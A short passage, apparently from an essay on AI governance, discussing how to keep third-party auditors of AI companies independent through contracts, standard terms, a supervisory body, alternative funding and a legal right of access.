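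A multi-year contract that the company cannot end early would protect a grader who reports bad news. Brundage and colleagues suggest published standard terms, so that companies cannot look for the most lenient auditor, and a supervisory body like the PCAOB to inspect the auditors' work. They also urge research into ways of paying auditors other than through the client. Until such arrangements exist, a grader can announce in advance that she will treat a refusal of access, or an early end to the review, like any other unexplained gap in the evidence and limit the grade accordingly. A company would then gain less by shutting her out, but a right of access would have to come from a law, such as the audit requirement that Illinois plans for 2028.
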